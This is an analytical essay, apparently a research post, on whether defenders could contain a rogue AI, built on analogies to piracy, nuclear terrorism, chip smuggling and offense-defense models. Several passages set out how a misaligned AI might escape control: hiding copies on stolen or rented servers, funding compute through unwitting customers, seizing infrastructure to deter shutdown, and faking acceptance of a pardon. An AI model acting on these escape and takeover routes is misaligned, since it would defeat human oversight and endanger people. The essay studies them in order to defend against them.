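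Other estimates of what piracy cost its victims, relative to what it earned the pirates, vary widely. The World Bank inferred from trade statistics that piracy cost the world economy about $18 billion a year, or 340 times the ransoms paid in an average year. *The Welfare Cost of Lawlessness* (Besley, Fetzer and Mueller 2015) used shipping contracts instead and found that the rise in attacks in 2008 increased shipping costs on exposed routes by 8 to 12 percent. It estimated that piracy caused more than $630 million in losses while earning the pirates about $120 million, a ratio of about five to one. The studies count different things, but in all of them piracy cost its victims several times what it earned the pirates.

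None of these numbers is k, the offense-defense ratio, because ransoms measure what pirates earned, not what they spent. The cost per dollar of ransom can also rise because the defense is working, as it did in 2012. If guards had stopped every attack, ransoms would have been zero and the cost per dollar infinite.

But the figures do show that defenders can spend far more than attackers gain and still win, so long as the attackers are small. Six billion dollars is less than a hundredth of one percent of world output that year, and shipping companies paid most of it and kept trading. A rogue AI with 1 percent of the world's compute would be far larger relative to its opponents than the pirates were. If the defenders had to use 40 times as much compute as the AI, they would need 40 percent of the world's supply, and at 180 times they would need more than exists.

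The victory also depended on continued spending. The World Bank warned in 2013 that patrols and armed guards worked only while they stayed in place, and that they might be too expensive to keep up forever. According to Bellish, 99.4 percent of the money in 2012 went on recurring costs and almost nothing on long-term prevention. In the same report, the foundation's founder, Marcel Arsenault, distinguished sharply between suppressing piracy and solving it.

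He was right to worry. *Somali pirates hijack oil tanker off Yemen in latest attack* (Faruk, 2026) reports that Somali pirates seized six commercial vessels between April and August 2026. A European Union naval force (EUNAVFOR) was still patrolling the area and had some success. EUNAVFOR's *Atalanta Liberates Iranian-Flagged Vessel Hijacked off the Coast of Somalia* describes how pressure from the force's ships and aircraft, together with Somali police on shore, made pirates abandon a fishing boat twelve days after they had taken it.

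Larger ships were harder to free once the pirates had brought them to the Somali coast. EUNAVFOR's *Update on the Piracy Incidents off the Northern Coast of Somalia* (2026) covers five of them. Pirates held the cargo ship Sward for four and a half months before leaving it. They had held the tanker Honour 25 for more than five months when police from the Somali region of Puntland raided it, and five crew members died in the operation. In mid-October they still held the tanker Asana. A European warship could sink a hijacked tanker, but that would kill the hostages, so a few men with rifles could hold out for months against an opponent with far more firepower.

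The pirates also needed help on land. Ransom negotiations could take months, during which they needed a safe anchorage, and food, water and khat, a stimulant leaf, for the guards. The World Bank (2013) identified 27 places where pirates had anchored captured ships. It estimated that 70 to 86 percent of the proceeds were split between the pirates' leaders and the officials, businessmen, clan elders and militias who let them operate. The Bank therefore wanted governments to concentrate on these backers and to help build a working Somali state.

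### Would a rogue AI need a port?

A rogue AI's nearest equivalents of a port are probably compute, hosting and payments. It has to run on somebody's chips and use somebody's electricity. To get more chips than it can steal, it has to pay for them through a bank, a cryptocurrency exchange or a human accomplice. Defenders could pressure all of these businesses. Barak favors "know your customer" rules, under which companies check who is using their AI systems. Governments could apply similar rules to firms that rent out servers, and a firm that kept renting to anonymous customers might face lawsuits like the ones the East India Company brought against shipowners. As with piracy, these measures would work badly if some country found it profitable to host rogue AIs.

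Hiding would be much easier for an AI than for pirates, because a stolen server looks like any other server, while a stolen tanker sitting off a beach for five months is easy to spot. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which an AI went conspicuously rogue and the players shut down servers all over the world. This took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would find a way to expand its power, although an AI with a few computers is extremely weak by Barak's measure. The exercise was a game, so its result mostly reflects what the players believed, but it suggests that shutting down servers, an AI's equivalent of ports, may be better at keeping the AI small than at getting rid of it.

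The other things pirates depended on are even less likely to limit an AI. Pirates needed crews, and by the 1720s a growing share of Atlantic pirates had been forced to join. An AI that can copy itself doesn't need recruits, provided it has the compute to run the copies. Pirates also needed buyers willing to handle stolen goods. An AI could sell programming or translation online to customers who didn't know what they were dealing with, and the police would have no stolen cargo to look for.

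The British also used fear to suppress piracy. In 1722 they hung the bodies of eight of Roberts's men in chains on the hills around Cape Coast Castle, in what is now Ghana, so that passing sailors would see them. It is hard to know what would have the same effect on an AI. Carlsmith expects capable misaligned systems to want to keep operating, so the threat of deletion might deter an AI, but less so if it had copies elsewhere. It is also unclear whether a pardon would work. The crew with £1,200 a man stopped because they had enough to live on. An AI that wanted as much of something as possible would never have enough, so it might accept the pardon, keep its gains and wait for a better opportunity. An AI with more modest aims might really stop, and offering it a deal could then be easier than hunting down every copy.

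In all these cases, the defenders' greatest protection was that the pirates could not destroy them. Britain could leave much of the fighting to merchants and tolerate a commodore who sold drink to a pirate, because the worst result was more robbery. Suppressing the Atlantic pirates took ten years, but they never endangered the British state. If pirates had been able to destroy London, Britain could not have safely taken so long to learn how to suppress them.

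## What does the absence of nuclear terrorism show?

A terrorist with a nuclear bomb could destroy a city, which a pirate could not, but no terrorist group has ever detonated one. This appears to support Boaz Barak's claim that superior power keeps dangerous groups marginal, since terrorists are at least as outmatched as pirates were. How strongly it supports the claim depends on what stopped the terrorists and whether the same obstacles would stop a rogue AI.

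### Allison against Mueller

In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, who had designed American nuclear bombs, warned that in another ten or fifteen years it would be too late to keep terrorists from building one. In 2003 John Negroponte, the American ambassador to the United Nations, saw a high probability that al-Qaeda would attempt an attack with a weapon of mass destruction within two years. In a book published a year later, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison called nuclear terrorism the ultimate preventable catastrophe and judged that, on the current path, a nuclear attack on America in the next decade was more likely than not.

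John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, called the likelihood of a terrorist nuclear bomb "vanishingly small". Reason's *Who's Still Afraid of Osama?* contrasted this with Allison's view that nuclear terrorism was "inevitable" on the current course. According to a Belfer Center reply to the skeptics, Mueller also believed that others had exaggerated al-Qaeda's intentions and abilities, and that an obsession with worst cases had led to harmful policies. Experts' estimates of the annual probability of an attack ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two.

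Events have favored Mueller. The decade after Allison's book passed without a nuclear attack. His article *Nuclear Terrorism* (Allison 2018) then gave better-than-even odds of a successful attack in the decade that began in 2015, and that decade also passed without one. Allison defends his first forecast by saying that he never predicted what would happen if governments changed course. According to PRISM's summary of his article (PRISM 2018), he credits the destruction of much of al-Qaeda, the Iran nuclear deal and a series of Nuclear Security Summits with preventing "the future we feared". He may be right, but this defense makes the first forecast very hard to test, because he could explain either outcome.

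### How much can a quiet record prove?

Suppose the chance of an attack is p in every year, and that each year is independent of the others. Then the chance of n years without an attack is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Even odds over a decade correspond to an annual risk p of about 6.7 percent. If that was the true risk from 2004 on, the chance of no attack in the 22 years to 2026 was about 22 percent. The absence of an attack is therefore evidence against Allison's estimate, but it isn't decisive. Someone who in 2004 considered his estimate and a risk of practically zero equally plausible should now give his estimate a probability of about 18 percent.

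The record is even weaker evidence against smaller risks. The 25 years without an attack since September 11, 2001 exclude only an annual risk above about 11 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Excluding a risk of 1 percent a year would take about 300 years without an attack. Yet 1 percent a year adds up to a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in a century, which nobody would accept if the catastrophe were a permanent AI takeover. For a disaster that leaves no survivors, a record of years without one is weaker evidence still, because anyone alive to check will find that it hasn't happened.

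It may also be better to count attempts than years. If only two or three groups made a serious attempt, the evidence is two or three failures, however many years went by. And the formula assumes that p stays the same, which people who worry about AI deny. The reasons past plots failed are therefore better evidence than the number of years without a bomb.

### What stopped the terrorists?

The most obvious reason terrorists have never set off a nuclear bomb is that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes a large industrial plant, so terrorists would have to steal or buy it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world had about 1,240 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 570 tons of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. A simple bomb needs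 tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. International inspectors safeguard less than 1 percent of the world's highly enriched uranium, and nearly all the rest belongs to nuclear-armed states that guard it themselves. The material is scarce for terrorists mainly because those states have kept hold of it.

They haven't done so perfectly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a database of nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped official control. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), it lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025, of which 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Only 14 percent of all incidents involved nuclear material. Many of the others involved radioactive sources from industry or medicine, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Power Technology's *IAEA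 reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* reports that of 290 trafficking cases up to then, 12 involved enriched uranium and two plutonium. Most seizures of material that could be used in a weapon came to a few grams, and the last one to reach kilograms was in 1994.

These figures are reassuring but incomplete. Countries report voluntarily, and Nuclear Engineering International notes that only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. Nobody knows how many sales succeeded. The typical trafficker in the database is an opportunist who wants money and has little planning or skill, and some try to sell material that isn't radioactive. Skilled traffickers may be very rare, or the police may not catch them. The lack of any explosion in more than thirty years makes the first explanation more likely, though a buyer who got the uranium might still have failed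 to make a bomb.

Lack of motive also explains part of the record. Most terrorist groups want a state, a policy change or a ransom, and a nuclear explosion would help with none of these. Al-Qaeda was an exception. *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn and Wier, 2005) describes its repeated attempts to buy stolen nuclear material and recruit weapon scientists, as well as the crude bomb drawings found in its Afghan camps. So Mueller's claim that others exaggerated terrorists' intent is hard to defend for al-Qaeda's leaders, even if he was right about their ability.

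Security work probably mattered most against groups like al-Qaeda. Building a bomb takes time, specialists and a safe place to work, and al-Qaeda lost its safe place when the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001. It's harder to say how much the later efforts Allison praises contributed, since seizures of kilograms of nuclear material had stopped ten years before his book came out.

Even a group with a safe haven would still face the technical difficulty. In a University of Ottawa paper, Kwok recounts an argument, which Mueller took from the security analyst Michael Levi, that a nuclear plot requires twenty steps and ends if any one of them fails. If the steps are independent and the plotters have an even chance at each, they succeed about once in a million attempts. With a one-in-three chance at each step, the odds fall to about one in 3.5 billion, which is close to the lowest of the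 experts' estimates.

Scarce material, difficult work, hostile police and a shortage of would-be bombers together explain the record without requiring much luck. But Levi's steps are not really independent. A group good enough to manage the first ten would probably do better than average at the other ten, so the one-in-billions figures are much too low for the most capable group, which is the one that matters.

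### Aum Shinrikyo and the supply of competence

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had the motive and the money that most terrorist groups lack. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached a coming apocalypse. It had thousands of followers, including trained chemists and biologists, and assets that may have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. The cult looked for uranium on a sheep station it bought in Western Australia, and a senior member made notes about the price of a Russian warhead, but neither led to a nuclear weapon.

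The cult's other weapons programs got further, but not nearly as far as its budget should have allowed. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building, but they had used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody fell ill. The factory they built to make the nerve agent sarin by the ton never worked properly. In March 1995 members carried bags of impure sarin onto five Tokyo subway trains and pierced the bags with sharpened umbrella tips, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. An expert team with the same budget could have killed far more.

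The Japanese state was far stronger than Aum, but its strength had little to do with this outcome. The cult killed seven people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, yet the police did not raid its main compound until two days after the subway attack. Aum had years to work but wasted them through its own mistakes, so the case should not count as a success for superior power.

AI could remove many such mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, David Allison and Herzog (2025) discuss states that want the bomb, but their reasoning also applies to cults. Much of what a weapons program needs is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally get from experienced colleagues, and they expect AI to supply more and more of it. General-purpose models could do this, because companies have good commercial reasons to make them excellent at science and engineering,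 and some of that skill carries over to weapons.

If better advice raised the plotters' chance at each of Levi's twenty steps from one in three to nine in ten, their chance of finishing would rise from one in 3.5 billion to about 12 percent. A defense made up of many separate difficulties can therefore be very strong against incompetent plotters but surprisingly weak against those who are good at every step. But if the chance of getting the uranium stayed at one in a thousand however clever the plotters were, they would succeed only about once in 7,400 attempts, even with nine chances in ten at each of the other nineteen steps. A single obstacle that intelligence doesn't remove can give more protection than all the others combined. Biological weapons are more worrying partly because they need no material that is comparably hard to get.

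Allison and Herzog also regard fissile material as the critical point. The final assembly of a bomb can take place in a small laboratory and is hard to observe, while enriching uranium or extracting plutonium tends to require big buildings or give off detectable emissions. They describe the contest by a simple index,

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t),

in which P is a proliferator's ability to hide and D is the world's ability to detect. (This D is not the D of Barak's argument.) They set P at 20 and D at 50 to begin with, so detection starts 30 points ahead. The numbers are only assumptions. What drives the result is that P grows smoothly with commercial technology, while D tends to jump after a crisis, as it did when inspectors discovered Iraq's secret program in 1991. If P gains more than 30 points before the next jump, the odds favor the proliferator. AI can also help inspectors, for example by searching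 satellite images and trade records, but the agencies that would use it often take years to adopt new tools.

Unlike a cult that asks an AI for help, a rogue AI would already have the competence but would lack the money, hands and laboratory that Aum had. It might also have less use for a nuclear explosion, which would destroy the power stations and chips it runs on.

### North Korea

Barak's example of relative power in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* is a state, North Korea. He writes that it has more than 50 bombs at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and probably chemical and biological weapons too. Two hundred years ago, it might have ruled the world with these. Today it ranks 178th in GDP per capita, and nobody expects it to conquer its neighbors. The example convincingly illustrates that absolute power doesn't bring dominance.

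The example is much weaker as evidence that defenders could restrain a rogue AI, because North Korea is in some ways easy to deter. Kim Jong Un wants to live and stay in power, and he rules a country that he can't move or hide. If he used a nuclear weapon, the United States would know whom to strike and where, and he knows it. A rogue AI with hidden copies would be harder to threaten, and one that cared only about some outcome in the world might accept its own destruction to bring it about.

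North Korea also got the bomb even though nearly everyone who wanted to stop it was far stronger. Inspectors caught it secretly extracting plutonium in the early 1990s. In 1994, before North Korea had any nuclear weapons, the United States considered bombing its reactor but was deterred by conventional artillery that could have devastated Seoul. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. A rogue AI that had taken control of something people depend on, such as a power grid, might also be able to deter stronger opponents while it was still weak.

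Only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than forecasters expected. The Cato Institute recalls a 1958 prediction of a rapid rise in the number of nuclear powers by the mid-1960s, and in 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb in the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, explains in Asterisk that the number stayed small mostly because governments decided that the drawbacks of having the bomb outweighed the benefits. Alliances, inspections and sanctions influenced many of those decisions. Efforts to stop governments determined to build the bomb have a mixed record, and North Korea is not a rare exception. Of six states with illicit programs after 1974, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea succeeded, while Iraq, Syria and Libya failed. Israel bombed reactors in two of the three that failed. Robichaud thinks that a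 careful cheater with enough patience will probably succeed.

A misaligned AI that wanted power would be like the few states determined to get nuclear weapons, not the many that were content without them. Once such an opponent has such a weapon, superior power can only deter its use. Deterrence has been enough with North Korea for twenty years, and it is close to the uneasy arrangement Carlsmith describes, in which humans share the world with an AI they can't dislodge.

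### Bomb fuel, model weights and chips

If the nuclear record depends so heavily on one scarce material, it matters whether AI has anything similar. A model's weights, which are its trained parameters, are not similar, because they are a computer file that a thief can copy without removing the original. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that people can notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border, whereas very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it. Removing the safeguards from such a model is also cheap and easy.

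Advanced chips are a closer match to fissile material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which propose controlling chips as governments control fissile material. Few companies can make advanced chips, and training a leading model takes a great many of them. Robichaud agrees that computing power is the most likely choke point, because large clusters of servers are visible, but he adds that it is hard to tell whether the computers inside are doing good or harm. A country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade uranium, but chips have no comparable dividing line, since those used to design medicines could also run a rogue AI.

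The United States has tested this kind of control since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. (The H100 is a common unit for comparing AI chips.) The estimate's 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. The cases behind the estimate range from a college student with six chips to employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and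 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, though he maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, complains that Huang could not or would not say how many chips had been smuggled, which McGuire considers the most important number.

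Many of the senators' questions concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes an audit in late 2025 in which Nvidia failed to find about 50,000 of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips in other warehouses, but for some time Nvidia could not account for more than a third of a major customer's chips.

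Chinese companies could also use chips without bringing them into China. Megaspeed rented them out from data centers in Southeast Asia, which was generally legal. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, lists remote access, smuggling and third-country intermediaries as ways around the controls. In November 2026 the US government began to require licenses for exports to several countries in the region and barred China from renting large numbers of chips that it is not allowed to buy.

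The last known seizure of kilograms of weapons-usable nuclear material was more than thirty years ago, while smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of AI chips in about two years. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips made up roughly 3 percent of the world's AI compute. By Barak's argument, a rogue AI with that much compute would be too strong for everyone else combined if k, the offense-defense ratio, were above about 32.

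A rogue AI would find it harder to get that many chips. The smugglers had rich customers in a country where selling the banned chips is legal, and dealers there could advertise online. An AI without a government or a large company behind it would have no such help, and the electricity for so many chips is hard to hide. The servers that one Bangkok firm reportedly received in the Supermicro case would have needed more than 100 megawatts, according to Grunewald, when all the data centers in Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. That was a good reason to suspect that the servers had gone elsewhere. An AI that ran on a few hundred rented chips would leave no such clue, but it would also be weak.

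## How large an advantage do defenders need?

Terrorists have never built a nuclear bomb, partly because the physics of a bomb happens to require material that is very hard to get. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A state in that world could have a million times the resources of any terrorist and still be unable to protect its cities, because k, the number of units of defense needed to offset one unit of attack, would be enormous.

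### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

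Here "by default" means while the world stays in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime in advance, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems. People also have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

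Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities that don't involve weak attackers, such as a weapon that gives a huge advantage to whichever great power strikes first. The important case for containment is a weapon that is easy to make, where the damage from a single success matters as much as the difficulty of making it. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb. If the same five people could spend the year making a disease that killed billions, he expects civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

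Bostrom's story is a problem for Barak's reply that aligned superintelligences would find such a technology first, because in the story a well-meaning physicist does find it first. Leo Szilard works out the easy bomb in 1933 and sees that he must keep it secret. He can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Even if the American government bans nuclear physics, somebody leaks the idea or discovers it again. Szilard's lead doesn't help because he can't use it to build a defense. Superintelligent defenders would presumably find more defenses than he could, but Bostrom notes that for some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, no protective technology may be possible.

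In the comments on *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak extended his COVID-19 example, suggesting that in an extreme case governments could confine people to their homes for weeks or months and hand out gas masks while experts looked for a solution. One commenter replied that the world spent far more on fighting COVID-19 than anyone would need to spend on creating such a pandemic. So the response to COVID-19 is good evidence that governments can raise D, the resources spent on defense, but it also suggests that k is high for diseases.

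Barak and Bostrom may disagree less than they appear to. Bostrom proposes much stronger preventive policing and global governance. If the customer checks and monitoring that Barak favors worked well enough to catch nearly every dangerous project early, the world would no longer be in Bostrom's default condition.

### Many dangers in a few years

Aaron Scher, another commenter, accepts that k is finite for nearly all dangerous technologies but still expects defense to fail. He predicts that superintelligence would squeeze about a hundred years of progress into five. Many lethal technologies would arrive in that time, and defenders would have to be ready for each one. He compares the defenders to people facing an asteroid in 1825, when stopping it would have taken finite resources but more than anyone had.

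If twenty dangerous technologies appear and defenders have an independent 95 percent chance of being ready for each, they have only a 36 percent chance of being ready for all twenty. At 99 percent each, the figure is 82 percent. These figures are probably too low, because defenders who were good enough to handle nineteen of the technologies would be likely to handle the twentieth too. But Scher is right that a general argument about relative power doesn't establish a 99 percent chance for every technology.

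Scher also guesses at the ratio for engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons: "Maybe not 1000:1, but definitely not 1:1". Barak could accept that, as long as k stays well below the defenders' actual lead.

### Fifty attackers and five thousand defenders

The most specific exchange about k began with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely when it may be misaligned. He guessed that about 50 expert biologists trying to do as much damage as possible could in principle create an organism that would kill most of humanity, if nobody directly stopped them. But he added that if American intelligence agencies tried to stop them, they might find it fairly easy. Another commenter thought the project would be too hard and that people could find ways to counter it.

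Barak answered that if 50 experts were trying to cause harm and 5,000 were trying to foresee and prevent it, he thought "we have a good shot." A critic on Greenblatt's side of the argument agreed that the ratio of defenders to attackers needed is finite, but suggested that to prevent the killing of 90 percent of people it is probably above 10, and plausibly far above 100 during some intermediate period of technological development. Keeping deaths below 30 percent might then take more than 5,000 experts. The critic also thought that confining people to their homes would do little against the threat under discussion and might make things worse.

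These numbers are guesses. Barak says that he is no expert in biology, and the critic offers no measurements. But even Barak's optimistic example gives the defenders a hundredfold advantage, which is a lot to ask when the resource is compute. Containment requires D > kA, where A is the compute that attackers use. If rogue AIs hold 1 percent of the world's compute and k is 100, the defenders need more than 100 percent, and only 99 percent is left. More generally, the largest share that rogue AIs can hold before containment fails is:

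| k | If defenders use all other compute | If defenders use 20 percent of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 percent | 2 percent |
| 100 | 0.99 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.1 percent | 0.02 percent |

Defenders can therefore survive a high k if rogue AIs are small enough. With k at 100, a rogue AI with a ten-thousandth of the world's compute would force defenders to devote just over 1 percent of the world's compute to defense. They could easily spare that if the AI stayed that small and they knew roughly how small it was.

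Defenders need a somewhat larger advantage when the attacker can choose its weapon. Suppose k is 100 for disease and 10 for attacks on computers. A rogue AI can put everything into whichever attack looks better, so defenders who must prepare in advance need 110 times its resources, enough to block either. They need less if they can move resources quickly once they see which attack is coming. Software engineers with AI assistance might switch tasks within hours, but a vaccine factory can't switch to repairing operating systems. Finding the rogue AI and shutting down its servers avoids this problem because it reduces A for every kind of attack at once.

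### Ninety percent or ninety-nine

Barak and his critic also disagreed about how much harder it would be to kill 99 percent of people than 90 percent. Barak thinks it is likely to be at least ten times as hard, while the critic thinks it is closer to twice as hard.

The formula behind the S-shaped damage curve, damage = x² / (1 + x²), gives an answer between the two, a little over three times the effort. Changing the exponent in the formula from 2 to n makes the multiple

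11^(1/n).

Barak's factor of ten requires an n of about 1, and the critic's factor of two requires an n of about 3.5. But when n is 1, the curve has no flat part at the bottom. An attacker with a tenth of the effort needed to do half the maximum damage would do 9 percent of the maximum, compared with 0.03 percent when n is 3.5. The S-shape is comforting if weak attackers are nearly harmless and the last survivors are very hard to reach, but no curve in this family has both properties. A lopsided curve could have both, but Barak would need some evidence that the real curve is lopsided in that way.

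The critic doubts that the difference matters much for takeover. If an AI started with 0.1 percent of the world's resources and destroyed 99.95 percent of its adversaries while keeping its own resources intact, it would be about twice as strong as everyone left and could outgrow them. An AI whose goal was only to rule might need to do much less damage. Barak conceded that the prospect of an AI killing 90 percent of people is "not very reassuring", and said he had meant only to explain the shape of the curve.

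### An advantage that changes sides

So far k has been a fixed number for each kind of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that k can change just because both sides invest more, even with the same weapons. In several kinds of conflict, they find that growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Their simplest example is the search for software flaws. A program contains N flaws, and the attacker and the defender search for them independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and neither side has enough effort to find them all, the expected number of usable flaws is

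S = A × (N − D) / N.

In a program with 100 flaws, if both sides spend 10 units, the attacker finds 10 flaws and the defender misses nine of those on average, so S is 9. At 50 units each, S rises to 25. At 90 units each, it falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero because the defender has found every flaw.

Suppose the defender wants to keep S to one. This takes 50 units against an attacker with 2 (a ratio of 25 to one), 90 against an attacker with 10 (nine to one), and 98 against an attacker with 50 (about two to one). The necessary advantage shrinks because there are only so many flaws to find. This is the strongest theoretical point in Barak's favor in the dispute, since an enormous increase in AI effort on both sides could reduce the advantage defenders need.

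The same reasoning applies to an army defending a border. When both sides have few troops, the attacker can concentrate its forces at a weak point and break through. But a defender with enough troops can cover the whole line, which should then hold because attackers usually need about three times the defenders' strength at the point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940 because France had not extended them along the Belgian border. They think the war might have gone notably better for the defense if both countries had spent twice as much.

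But the advantage shifts to the defender only if the defender can eventually cover every route, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt is possible in missile defense. Suppose a ship fires three interceptors at every incoming missile, each with an even chance of hitting. On average, one missile in eight gets through. If the enemy fires 8 missiles, one hits the ship on average, and if it fires 800, 100 do, even though the ship has also fired a hundred times as many interceptors. To keep the average at one hit, the ship would need nearly ten interceptors per missile. More investment on both sides therefore helps the attacker, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before there were enough to stop every missile.

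History doesn't settle which pattern is more common. Death rates in war show no clear long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons, which some writers find reassuring. O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, grants that this hints at some stability, but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between offense and defense. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it far easier to destroy a city, but nobody has used them in war since 1945.

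### Software and disease

Defenders seem to have their best chance of covering every weakness in software. They can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and one repair can protect every user. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that if automated tools tend to find the same flaws, defenders gain because they are more likely to find the flaws an attacker has found. Their model fits Kapoor and Narayanan's observation that programs that search for flaws have so far helped defenders more than attackers.

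The model leaves out two things that make real software harder to defend. First, it assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but AI now helps people write far more code than before. If both sides' efforts grow from 10 to 100 units and the number of flaws also grows from 100 to 1,000, S rises from 9 to 90 and the flaws never come close to running out. Second, it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, someone has to write a fix and every user has to install it, and a hospital may rely for years on old equipment that nobody can update. An AI that finds a thousand flaws in a day therefore helps the defender only as quickly as those flaws can be fixed.

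Biology looks worse for defenders at present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that leading AI models outperform experts on tests of troubleshooting virology lab work. It also reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These findings concern A more than k, since they show who could attack rather than how much defense each attack would require. Casey Aveggio and colleagues examined k itself in a 2025 report for the RAND Corporation, summarized in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, and concluded that biology currently favors the attacker.

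Covering every route of attack is harder in biology than it might be in software, because defenders can't repair the human body the way they repair a program, and they can't prepare a separate vaccine for every possible disease. But cleaning the air works against airborne diseases in general, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Broad defenses like this are probably the way to lower k for disease.

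### Buterin's case for armor

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the fullest case for such defenses in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He criticizes the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 takes control of the world and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He thinks the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers but leaves everyone else's defenses roughly where they are, even though it includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

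Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the combined measures would be just enough to stop measles from spreading. Without testing and quarantine, the reduction would be only sixfold and measles would still spread. Those measures depend on people learning that they are infected, which the weapon in the scenario is designed to prevent, so he also wants sensors that look for unfamiliar viruses in the environment.

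Buterin expects software to favor defenders in the end, because developers will use AI to find the flaws in critical programs before releasing them. He wants people to have a loyal AI on their own devices to defend them against superhumanly persuasive AI, and it should be only slightly less capable than the AI trying to persuade them. He admits that giving everyone such a defense within a few years would be hard, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and others who make important decisions.

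Buterin says that even with these defenses, a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. He claims only that an AI which already has a powerful position would hesitate to attack if the attack might partly fail. This is plausible for an AI like Consensus-1, which has a lot to lose. A small rogue AI that expected the defenders to find it soon would have less reason to wait. But Buterin's argument is about the strongest AI in the world. If his defenses could make even that AI hesitate, they ought to work much better against the weak rogues that Barak has in mind.

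Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". In terms of Barak's argument, armor lowers k and hunting lowers A. Hunting requires someone with the power to search everywhere. Buterin fears that a powerful AI could take over the hunters' surveillance system and use it for attack, whereas armor such as a network of air filters would be much less useful to it.

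Defensive technology can also make war between states more likely. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that peace depends more on statecraft than on technology, and that missile defense, for example, can be very destabilizing. A country that can stop its enemy's missiles has less to fear from starting a war. Cleaner air in one country's buildings, by contrast, doesn't make any other country easier to attack. The essay accepts that some defensive technology is very promising for AI and especially for biology, if governments introduce it carefully.

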